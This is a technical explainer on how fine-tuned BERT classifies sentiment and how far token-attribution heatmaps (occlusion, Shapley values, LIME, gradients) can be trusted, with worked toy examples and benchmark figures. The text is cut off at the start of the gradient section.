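# Explaining BERT sentiment classification: which words drive predictions and how far token heatmaps can be trusted

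## How BERT classifies sentiment and what a heatmap shows

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. BERT, a neural network for text that Google researchers introduced in 2018, is one of the standard tools for it. After extra training on labelled reviews, a BERT classifier takes in a text and outputs "positive" or "negative". This label is usually right, but it comes without an explanation. A token heatmap is an attempt to explain the prediction afterwards by shading each word according to its attribution score, the number that a given method assigns to the word for its part in the prediction.

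How dark a word appears in a heatmap depends partly on the model and partly on how someone drew the heatmap. Knowing how the classifier gets from text to label helps separate the two.

### From sentence to label

Before BERT classifies a sentence such as "this movie was not bad", a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units that BERT works on. The vocabulary has 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). All five words in this sentence are common enough to be single tokens, but a rarer word such as "charmless" may be split into "charm" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. The tokenizer also adds a special symbol, [CLS], at the front and another, [SEP], at the end, so the input has seven tokens.

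Each token then becomes a vector called the input embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base-sized model. It is the sum of three learned vectors that represent the token, its position, and the segment it belongs to. The segment matters only when the input contains two texts. Without the position vector, BERT could not distinguish "not bad, just long" from "just bad, not long", because the next step does not itself account for word order.

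That step is self-attention, and it is where tokens exchange information. BERT-base has 12 layers, each with a self-attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who give this formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all tokens, one per row. For "bad", the layer takes the dot product of its query with each of the seven tokens' keys, including its own, and divides each result by the square root of the key length d_k. Softmax then raises e to each of the seven results and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output for "bad" is the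 sum of the seven value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If the weight on "not" is large, much of the new vector for "bad" comes from "not". In this way, a negator (a word such as "not" that changes the sentiment of other words) can change the vector of a cue word (a word such as "bad" that carries sentiment by itself).

BERT-base does this 12 times in parallel in every layer. Each of these parallel units, called an attention head, has its own matrices and uses queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The model's 12 layers therefore contain 144 heads, which compute 7,056 attention weights for our five-word sentence.

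The feed-forward step works on one token at a time. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it back to 768. Around both steps runs a residual connection, a path that copies the vector past the step unchanged and adds it to the step's output:

$$\mathrm{output}=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x+\mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$$

LayerNorm rescales the result to keep the numbers in a steady range. Because of the residual connections, the vector at the sixth position retains some information about the word "bad". After 12 rounds of mixing, it also contains information from other positions, and the same is true of the vector at every other position.

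The classifier uses only one of the seven final vectors, the one at [CLS]. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, write the last step as a single learned matrix W applied to that vector h, followed by a softmax. (The official model also has a pooling layer, an extra transformation of the [CLS] vector.) Multiplying by W gives two raw scores, or logits, one for each label. The difference between them is the logit margin m, and it fixes the probability:

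$$m = z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}}, \qquad p_{\text{pos}}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}+e^{z_{\text{neg}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

If the positive logit is 1.2 and the negative logit is −0.8, the margin is 2 and the probability of "positive" is 0.88. The label changes when the margin crosses zero. The probability hardly changes when the margin is far from zero. Increasing the margin from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but increasing it from 6 to 7 raises the probability only from 0.998 to 0.999. A word that changes the margin by one can therefore seem decisive or negligible when measured by probability, depending on the rest of the text.

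No term in these last formulas gives the contribution of "bad" alone. In a classifier that adds up a weight for each word, anyone can look up what "bad" contributed, but BERT has no such weight. Someone has to define "contributed" before calculating it, and the methods differ because they define it differently.

### Fine-tuning and the review datasets

BERT learns its parameters in two stages. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a 3.3-billion-word corpus of books and Wikipedia articles and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. The network also learned to predict whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning then adds the matrix W and continues the training on labelled examples. With two labels, W has only 1,536 parameters, compared with 110 million in the rest of the network, but fine-tuning adjusts all of them together. For tasks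 of this kind, Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled data, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so a heatmap describes one fine-tuned copy of BERT and not BERT in general. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned the model twice from different random starting points and compared the attribution scores of the two copies. For simple gradient scores, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.91, depending on the dataset. These correlations are high, but individual words can still rank differently in the two copies.

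Most of the evidence on heatmaps for sentiment comes from three collections of reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, is the most finely labelled. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) used a parser to split film-review excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes into 11,855 sentences, and each sentence into nested phrases. Three people rated each of the 215,154 distinct phrases on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-5 sorts these ratings into five classes. SST-2 drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and keeps two classes. Its standard training set has about 67,000 examples because it includes labelled phrases as well as 6,920 full sentences.

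The phrase labels are useful here because people rated whole phrases as well as the individual words in them. Socher and colleagues point out, for instance, that "not terrible" means less bad than "terrible" but does not mean "good".

IMDb consists of 50,000 full film reviews, half for training and half for testing. According to its documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, reviews whose writers gave four or fewer stars out of ten are labelled negative, and those with seven or more are labelled positive. No film appears in both halves, so a model gains little by memorising titles and actors. The Yelp data consist largely of restaurant reviews and come in two versions. According to *Improving BERT Fine-Tuning via Self-Ensemble and Self-Distillation* (2020), Yelp Full labels each review with one to five stars, while Yelp Polarity labels it only as positive or negative.

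SST-2 and IMDb both leave out neutral and near-neutral examples. A two-class model must still label faint praise such as "not bad" as either positive or negative.

Text lengths differ by more than a factor of ten, as the table shows. The SST-2 length comes from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). The other lengths come from Sun and colleagues, who counted word pieces.

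| Dataset | Classes | Average length in tokens | Accuracy of fine-tuned BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 20 | Devlin and colleagues: 93.5% |
| SST-5 | 5 | similar to SST-2 | Wu and Ong: 56.9% |
| IMDb | 2 | 292 | Sun and colleagues: 94.6%; Wu and Ong: 89.0% |
| Yelp Polarity | 2 | 177 | Sun and colleagues: 97.7% |
| Yelp Full | 5 | 179 | Sun and colleagues: 69.9%; Wu and Ong: 66.0% |

The two IMDb figures are surprisingly far apart for the same model on the same reviews, presumably because the training recipes differed. Review length also matters, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and about 13% of IMDb reviews are longer. Sun and colleagues got their best result by keeping the first 128 and the last 382 tokens of a long review. In *Analysis of the Evolution of Advanced Transformer-Based Language Models* (2023), BERT's F1 score on IMDb, which combines precision and recall,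 was 8.3 points lower with a limit of 64 tokens than with 384. A heatmap cannot colour words that were cut, however much they would matter to a human reader.

High accuracy on long reviews is weak evidence that a model handles "not" correctly. Socher and colleagues observe that methods that ignore word order can do well on long documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome". Sun and colleagues built IMDb classifiers on the output of single BERT layers. The classifier using the first layer got 89% of reviews right and the one using the twelfth got 94.6%, so most of the accuracy does not require much depth. SST is better for studying negation because its sentences are short and its phrases are labelled.

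BERT-style models are still useful for classification, although far larger language models now exist. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) recommends fine-tuned encoders (the BERT family of models) as the default in production for sorting text into a fixed set of labels. They matched or beat prompted large models in accuracy and cost one to two orders of magnitude less to run. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, also found that BERT-like models often did better across six datasets. The accuracy comparison will become outdated as large models improve, but the gap in running cost is harder to close. BERT's descendants are also still commonly used to classify film reviews. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) reached 93.0% accuracy on IMDb with RoBERTa, a retrained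 variant of BERT, and 92.6% with DistilBERT, a smaller one, with reviews limited to 128 tokens.

### From scores to colours

*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) gives a typical recipe for a heatmap on SST-2, and every step involves a decision. The researcher runs the sentence through the model, picks one of the two logits, and computes its gradient, which measures how fast the logit would change with a small change in each of the 768 numbers of each token's embedding. The researcher then combines the 768 results into one score per token and turns the scores into colours.

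The output to explain is one such decision. The recipe above takes the logit of the correct label, which on a misclassified sentence is the label the model did not choose. Other researchers take the top-scoring label instead, or the loss, the quantity that training minimises; *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares these two, for a different task. In a two-class model some of the options turn out to be equivalent. The gradient of the probability is

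$$\nabla p_{\text{pos}} = p_{\text{pos}}(1-p_{\text{pos}})\,\nabla m$$

Token scores for the probability differ from those for the margin only by a factor that is the same for every token, so the two heatmaps are identical once the scores are put on a common scale. Scores for the loss also differ from those for the margin only by a common factor, though this factor may reverse every sign. Scores for a single logit can differ in other ways, because a token that raises both logits by the same amount receives a score from either logit alone but has no effect on the margin, the probability or the label.

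Bastings and colleagues tested logits against probabilities on BERT and found that, of the methods they tried, the choice mattered only for integrated gradients. This fits the algebra, because integrated gradients averages the gradient over many points, and the factor p(1 − p) changes from point to point. The points lie between the real input and a baseline, an input that stands for "no information".

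Collapsing each token's 768 numbers into one score changes the heatmap far more. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to do this: the L2 norm (usually the square root of the sum of squares), the plain sum, and the dot product with the token's embedding. Taking the mean instead of the sum only divides every score by 768. In an invented example with three dimensions instead of 768, the embeddings are (1, −1, 0) for "not" and (1, −1, 1) for "bad".

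| Token | Gradient | Mean | L2 norm | Dot product with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (0.6, −0.5, −0.1) | 0 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| bad | (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | −0.2 | 0.35 | −0.2 |

With the mean, only "bad" is coloured, because the positive and negative entries for "not" cancel out. With the L2 norm, "not" is more than twice as dark as "bad", but neither word has a sign, so the heatmap cannot show the direction of its effect. The dot product restores the signs and widens the gap between the two words. All three columns use the same model and gradients.

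In real classifiers, the way a gradient is reduced to one score per token can also greatly change which tokens rank highest. Bastings and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on data with a planted shortcut, an artificial token that gave away the label, so that they knew what the model relied on. On SST-2, the L2 norm of the gradient ranked the planted token first in 99% of test sentences, while the mean of the same gradient did so in 41%.

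BERT can split a word such as "charmless" into "charm" and "less", but a reader wants one colour for the whole word. If the pieces score 0.3 and 0.1, the word gets 0.4 by adding, 0.2 by averaging and 0.3 by taking the larger. Adding tends to favour words that split into many pieces. Leaving the pieces unmerged is also a problem, because it produces fragments such as "ka" and "ni" in Wu and Ong's word rankings, which tell a reader nothing about sentiment.

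Many heatmaps divide all scores in a text by the largest one, so the top word always gets full colour. A text whose strongest word scores 0.02 then looks as vivid as one whose strongest word scores 2. If both texts shared a scale, the first would be almost white.

Heatmaps differ in what their colours mean. Bastings and colleagues use blue and purple for positive scores and red for negative ones, while Shanto and colleagues use red for positive and blue for negative. A positive score also does not always mean positive sentiment. If the scores measure support for the predicted label and that label is "negative", then "dreadful" has a positive score, and it would be wrong to read its colour as praise.

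Besides these decisions within a method, the choice of method also affects the heatmap. Bastings and colleagues drew four heatmaps of one SST-2 sentence for one BERT model. The token "eastwood" had the highest score under the L2 norm of the gradient and a middling score under integrated gradients. It had the lowest score under the dot product of gradient and embedding, and also under LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with words missing. A developer who suspects that the classifier has tied the name to a label could therefore find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

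A heatmap can be plausible, meaning it looks right to people, without being faithful to how the model reached its output. A plausible heatmap therefore doesn't establish which words the classifier used.

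## Importance measured by removing words

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier used a word is to remove the word and run the classifier again. Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME all work this way. They need only the model's outputs, so they apply to any classifier, including BERT. However, they can assign different importance to the same word, even in a two-word text.

### Four meanings of importance

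The question of which word drove a prediction can mean at least four things:

- What changes if the word goes and the rest of the text stays?
- What does the word do alone?
- What does the word add on average, as the other words come and go?
- How sensitive is the output to a small change in the word?

A toy classifier shows how far apart the answers can be. Its texts can contain only "not" and "bad", and its logit margin is

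$$f=-n-3b+6nb$$

where n is 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and b does the same job for "bad". An empty text has a margin of 0, "not" alone has −1, "bad" alone has −3, and "not bad" has 2, which makes the label positive.

Removing "not" lowers the margin from 2 to −3, so "not" scores 5. Removing "bad" lowers it from 2 to −1, so "bad" scores 3. The Shapley value instead averages the change a word makes to the margin over every order in which the words could be added. Adding "not" first changes the margin from 0 to −1, and adding it after "bad" changes the margin from −3 to 2. These changes are −1 and 5, so the Shapley value of "not" is their average, 2. For "bad", the changes are −3 and 3, so its Shapley value is 0.

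A heatmap of Shapley values would therefore leave "bad" blank, although removing the word flips the label to negative. Its value is correctly zero because two large, opposite effects cancel out in the average, so a blank word can still affect the prediction.

The scores can also disagree about direction. Let the margin for texts made of "not" and "good" be

$$f=-n+3g-4ng$$

so that "good" alone has a margin of 3 and "not good" has −2. By removal, "good" scores −1, because "not" alone has a margin of −1 and adding "good" lowers it to −2. By Shapley value, "good" scores 1, the average of 3 and −1. One heatmap would show the word as evidence for the negative label and the other as evidence against it.

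| Text and margin | Word | Removal | Alone | Shapley value | Small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad", 2 | not | 5 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| | bad | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| "not good", −2 | not | −5 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| | good | −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

For the last column, n, b and g can take any value, and the score is the slope of the margin at 1. It equals the removal score only because each toy function is a straight line in one variable when the other is fixed. The two scores differ once the margin is converted to a probability. Removing "not" from "not bad" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.83, while the slope of that probability is 0.52.

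The best column to use depends on what the heatmap is for. A developer who suspects that the name "eastwood" decides labels probably wants the removal score, because it measures how the prediction changes when the name is removed. Dividing the whole margin among the words requires scores that add up to it, and only those in the Shapley column do so in both examples.

### Occlusion

Occlusion computes the removal score and nothing else. The researcher runs the full text once, then once more for each token with that token missing, and records the differences:

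$$\mathrm{occ}_i=f(\text{full text})-f(\text{text without token } i)$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace word removal to image classification, where researchers slid a patch across a picture and recorded how the output changed. The method runs the model once on the full text and once for each token removed, so a text of 200 tokens takes 201 runs. No step is random, so repeating the calculation gives the same heatmap.

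The scores need not add up to the margin. In "not bad" they sum to 8, four times the margin, because each word gets full credit for an effect that requires both.

Repetition causes the opposite problem. Suppose a text reads "awful, awful" and the margin is −3 as long as at least one copy of the word is present. Removing either copy changes nothing, so both score 0 and the heatmap is blank even though the text is entirely negative. Shapley values give each copy −1.5. Film reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so low occlusion scores throughout a long review may only mean that the prediction didn't depend on any single word.

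### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. In a text, the tokens are the players and the margin is what they divide. With M tokens in a set N, and f(S) for the margin when only the tokens in S are present, the score of token i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

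The bracketed term is the change in the margin when token i is added to the tokens in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly those tokens come before i in a random ordering of the text's tokens. The sum is therefore the average change over all orderings, as in the two-word example.

This sum includes both the removal score and the effect of the word alone, each with a weight of 1/M. In "not bad" they make up the whole score. Each has a weight of 5% in a 20-token text and 0.5% in a 200-token text, so nearly all of a Shapley value for a long review comes from fragments of the review. Half the weight behind the score of "not" falls on fragments that do not contain "bad", because "bad" comes after "not" in half of all orderings.

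What recommends the formula is a uniqueness proof. Shapley showed that no other formula meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the margin of the full text minus the margin of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two tokens that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- Dummy: a token that never changes the margin gets 0.
- Additivity: if the margin is the sum of two functions, each token's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

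The toy function shows why these conditions allow only one set of scores. Additivity lets us score −n, −3b and 6nb separately and add the results. In −n, "bad" has no effect, so "not" gets all of the −1. Likewise, "bad" gets all of the −3. In 6nb, the two words are interchangeable, so each must get 3. The totals are 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad". "Bad" is blank because symmetry requires an even split of the interaction, the part that depends on both words together, regardless of how the classifier computes its output.

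Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed Shapley values as a common standard for explaining models and named them SHAP, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". They consider every method that explains an output with a function of this form:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z_i$$

Here z_i is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is not. LIME has the same form. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three properties at once. Local accuracy requires g to equal the model's output on the full text. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to score 0. Consistency requires that a token's score not fall if the model changes so that the token's contribution rises or stays the same in every context.

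The theorem takes f(S) as given, so someone still has to decide which output f measures and what it means for a token to be absent. Switching from the margin to the probability only rescales a plain gradient heatmap, but it can change the pattern of Shapley values. In the "not bad" example, the Shapley values for the probability are 0.30 for "not" and 0.08 for "bad", so "bad", which was blank when f was the margin, gets a faint colour. *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, a worked sentiment example from the SHAP software library, converts probabilities to log-odds, which are the same as the margin in a two-label classifier. LIME's text version normally works on probabilities, so a comparison of SHAP and LIME with their usual settings may be comparing two outputs as well as two methods.

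### Estimating Shapley values

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the margin for every subset of the text's M tokens, which takes 2^M model runs. That is 1,048,576 runs for 20 tokens and about 1.6 × 10^60 for 200, so Shapley heatmaps of whole reviews are always estimates.

One way to estimate the values is to average scores over random orderings of the tokens. For each ordering, the calculation starts with every token absent, restores them one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes. Each ordering takes about M runs and gives every token a score. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, as Sarpong and Commey note, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orderings.

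KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses regression instead. It draws random subsets of the tokens, runs the model on each, and finds the scores whose sums best match the outputs. The match is a least-squares fit in which a copy with |z| tokens left has the weight

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

This weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty one, so the fit has to reproduce those two outputs exactly. In a 20-token text, a copy with one token missing has a weight of 0.05, and a copy with ten missing has a weight of about 0.000001. But there are 184,756 ways to leave out ten tokens and only 20 ways to leave out one, so the copies missing ten tokens have about a fifth of the total weight of those missing one. If the fit includes every subset of tokens, it gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice, it includes only a small sample of the subsets.

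The SHAP library can also score groups of tokens before single tokens. According to its documentation, it uses a hierarchy that splits the whole text into two parts, then keeps splitting each part down to single tokens. SHAP scores the first two parts like "not" and "bad" in the toy example, giving each the average of its two contributions. It then repeats the calculation within each part, once with the other part present and once with it absent. The results are Owen values, which SHAP's *Exact explainer* describes as Shapley values applied recursively to nested groups.

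The sentence "this movie was not bad" can be split into two groups, "this movie was" and "not bad". The ordinary Shapley value for "not" uses all 16 combinations of the other four words. The grouped version uses only four, because "bad" and the block "this movie was" can each be present or absent. It never includes a fragment such as "movie not". With a balanced tree, the computation grows with the square of the sentence length instead of exponentially.

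However, the scores depend on the tree, and on long texts the calculation usually stops early. SHAP's *_partition.py*, in a copy that may be older than the current release, has a default limit of 500 runs. It gives an estimate of M(M − 1) runs for a complete calculation on a balanced tree of M tokens, which is 380 runs for 20 tokens and 39,800 for 200. The code divides the groups with the largest effects first, and when it reaches the limit, it leaves the remaining credit on whole groups. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an older notebook, defends this for text by arguing that credit for a contiguous chunk makes sense. That's reasonable for a chunk like "not bad", but if the chunk is half a sentence, the reader can't tell which word in it mattered.

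### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME fits a linear function to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of one text, rather than describing the classifier as a whole, and uses the coefficients as attribution scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the default version does this.

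For a text with d distinct words, LIME draws a number between 1 and d, every number being equally likely, and deletes that many words at random. It repeats this to make 5,000 copies and records the classifier's probability y for each. A copy that lacks a share t of the distinct words then gets the weight

$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. A copy that lacks a quarter of the words has a weight of 0.87, a copy that lacks half has 0.50, and a copy that lacks three quarters has 0.14. Only the number of missing words counts. A copy without "not" is as close to the original, by this measure, as a copy without "the".

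The last step is to find the intercept and coefficients β that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(y_i-\beta_0-\beta^{\top}z_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

where z_i records which words copy i contains, and the term with λ is a small penalty on large coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words an explanation may contain. A first regression selects the words and a second sets their scores, so a word can be blank in a LIME heatmap because it missed the cut.

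LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together. If a review calls the plot "not bad" and the acting "not good", LIME gives "not" a single score, even though the word makes the first phrase more positive and the second more negative. Occlusion and SHAP score the two positions separately.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrate LIME's value on a support vector machine, an older kind of model than BERT. It sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it gave the researchers something they could check in the data.

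LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of function, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as a linear approximation of the model under a particular choice of altered inputs. The weights on those inputs strongly affect the scores. In the "not bad" example, a linear fit to the margins of the four possible texts, with each text included once and no penalty, gives "not" 2 and "bad" 0 when all four texts have equal weight. These are the same as their Shapley values. LIME's default weights are 1 for the full phrase, 0.50 for each word alone and 0.0003 for the empty text. They give "not" 5.0 and "bad" 3.0, almost the same as the removal scores. Real LIME samples its altered copies at random, so it would not reproduce these figures, but here changing the weights alone takes "bad" from uncoloured to strongly coloured in a heatmap. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting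 model predictions* (2016) also found that LIME's weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects differently among the inputs.

Mardaoui and Garreau also know of no principled way to set LIME's bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. They do prove that LIME gives large scores to the words that decide the output of a small decision tree, and that it roughly recovers each word's true contribution in a linear model. These proofs support LIME's design, but BERT is neither kind of model, so they don't guarantee much about a BERT heatmap.

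### Model runs and sampling error

The methods differ enormously in cost, and some become more expensive with length while others do not.

| Method | Runs for 20 tokens | Runs for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 21 | 201 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 1.6 × 10^60 |
| Shapley values from 25 random orderings | about 500 | about 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP, library default | 2,088 | 2,448 |
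| Grouped SHAP, complete balanced tree | 380 | 39,800 |
| Grouped SHAP, limit of 500 | 380 | 500 |
| LIME, original default | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The KernelSHAP figures follow from SHAP's default of 2,048 runs plus two for each token. A text ten times as long therefore gets only 17% more runs with KernelSHAP, and no extra runs with LIME.

A fixed number of runs leaves more sampling error in a longer text. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured this error on a BERT-base classifier fine-tuned on Yelp Polarity. They estimated Shapley values five times for each of 500 reviews, changing only the random seed that determines which subsets the program draws. They then compared the resulting token rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two seeds put the tokens in the same order and 0 when the two orders are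 unrelated.

| Estimate | Rank correlation between seeds | Tokens shared by the two top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 runs | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 runs | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 runs | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 runs | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |
| 25 random orderings | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 |

With 200 runs, two KernelSHAP heatmaps of the same review from the same model share on average about one of their top five tokens. With 2,000 runs, about half of the top five still changes from seed to seed, and the SHAP library's default for a 200-token text is only slightly more than 2,000 runs. Yang and colleagues used Captum's implementation, so their figures may not carry over exactly to the SHAP library, but the overlap is low enough that a KernelSHAP heatmap of a long review should always be checked against a second one computed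 with another seed.

These results also complicate the case for preferring regression to random orderings. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* reports much more accurate estimates from regression, but it tested decision trees, one with 10 inputs and one that used only 3 of its 100 inputs. On BERT, random orderings were more consistent overall. For a Yelp review of average length (177 tokens), 25 orderings take about 4,400 runs of the model. They reached a correlation of 0.84 with fewer runs than KernelSHAP needed to reach 0.63. They took longer, presumably because the program restores tokens one at a time and so can process fewer copies in parallel. KernelSHAP with 8,000 runs did slightly better on the top five tokens.

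Stability fell as texts got longer on both datasets that Yang and colleagues tried, and it had already dropped considerably at 20 tokens, the average length for SST-2. They suggest this is because single words and short phrases can have a large effect on a text's label. An estimate is good only if the sample includes the right combinations of words, and the chance of drawing any given combination shrinks as the text grows. For example, the sample must include "not" and "bad" both together and separately, often enough to show what each does.

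A heatmap can also be unstable when the numerical error is small. Of all the settings, KernelSHAP with 25 runs had the smallest average squared difference between seeds (0.00 to two decimal places) but the least consistent ranking. When many scores are close together, tiny differences can reorder them.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their theorem requires increases with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor of e^{10/ν²}, about 10^69 at the default bandwidth. This is an upper bound, and real errors may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee accurate scores with 5,000 copies. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. Some software uses far fewer copies than they did, and the default in Interpreto, another explanation library, is 100.

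A software setting can also limit how many words are coloured. Since version 0.47 of the SHAP library, KernelSHAP keeps only ten features by default, so at least 190 tokens in a 200-token review are left blank, regardless of how they affected the prediction.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to train a second BERT to predict the scores. They first estimated Shapley values with 25 orderings for a set of training texts, then trained the second model to output those values directly. It takes under 50 milliseconds per text and returns the same scores every time because it involves no sampling. However, the heatmap is then one neural network's prediction about another, and its scores can be wrong even though they are consistent.

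### What takes the place of a removed word

BERT has no setting that marks a word as absent, so every method above must run it on a different sequence of tokens, which can be made in several ways.

| In place of the word | "this movie was not bad" without "not" | The same sentence without "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | this movie was bad | this movie was not |
| [MASK] | this movie was [MASK] bad | this movie was not [MASK] |
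| A sampled word | this movie was really bad | this movie was not funny |

Deletion, which LIME's original text version uses, can leave a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning if the deleted word is "not", or an incomplete sentence if it is "bad". It also shifts every later token one place to the left, which changes the token's position vector, so the deletion score includes the effect of that shift. Deleting word pieces is especially risky. If "charmless" is split into "charm" and "##less", deleting "##less" leaves "charm", and the score for "##less" measures the difference between an insult and a compliment.

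Replacing a word with [MASK] keeps every other token in its place. SHAP does this by default if the tokenizer has a mask token, and ferret, a library that applies LIME to BERT-style models, also masks by default. But BERT learned in pre-training to predict the hidden word from the words around it, so the vector at that position may come to resemble whatever word would fit rather than a neutral blank. In "this movie was [MASK] bad", that word could be "so" or "really", but also "not". Fine-tuning on ordinary reviews does not teach the classifier how to handle [MASK]. SHAP can also merge neighbouring masks into one, which shortens the text and shifts later tokens out of place.

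Another option is to replace the word with the tokenizer's unknown-word token, which *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) uses in its account of LIME. This also keeps the other words in position, and BERT isn't trained to guess the word that the token replaces. But BERT's tokenizer can build most rare words from pieces, so the unknown-word token seldom occurs in English reviews and its learned vector may not mean much. Yang and colleagues used the padding token, the filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long. If the program excludes padding from attention, this is close to deleting the word without shifting the others. Otherwise, the other tokens can attend to a symbol that BERT normally ignores.

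Any of these can produce texts unlike those the classifier was trained on, so its output may change because the input is unusual rather than because a particular word is missing. Replacing the word with samples from a language model avoids some of this, because the samples tend to fit the surrounding text. The classifier runs on each new version, and the score is the original margin minus the average of the new margins. This takes one classifier run per sample, and the score now compares the word with its likely alternatives instead of with nothing. In the toy example, "not bad" has a margin of 2 and "not" alone has −1, so deletion gives "bad" a score of 3. If the language model always sampled "good", the new margin would be −2 and "bad" would score 4. If it sampled "good" half the time and "bad" itself the other half, the average margin would be 0 and "bad" would score 2.

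Drawing the replacement without regard to the context, for instance by word frequency, takes less computation but produces sentences such as "this movie was the bad". Sarpong and Commey point out that sampling with and without context gives the same result only if the inputs are independent of one another, and words in a sentence are not.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using a context-sensitive f(S), the model's average output over all the ways to fill in the missing inputs that are consistent with those present. The text tool in the SHAP library instead makes a single masked copy for each subset and does no averaging. The scores usually called SHAP values for a BERT classifier are therefore Shapley values of a different function, the classifier's output on texts with [MASK] in them.

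## Importance measured by gradients and relevance propagation

Removal methods run BERT on altered texts, so each score depends partly on what replaced the missing word. Gradient methods can use the original text. They run the classifier once, then use a backward pass, as in training, to compute the slope of the margin with respect to every number in every token's embedding. Together, the two passes take about as long as three runs of the classifier, and the number of passes does not grow with the length of the text.

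However, a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, while a reader wants to know how much a whole word contributed to the prediction. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are two ways to estimate this contribution.

### Gradient norm and gradient times input

Let x_i be the embedding of token i and g_i the gradient of the margin with respect to it. Both are lists of 768 numbers. The two simplest scores are

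$$\mathrm{norm}_i=\lVert g_i\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{GI}_i=g_i\cdot x_i=\sum_{d=1}^{768}g_{i,d}\,x_{i,d}$$

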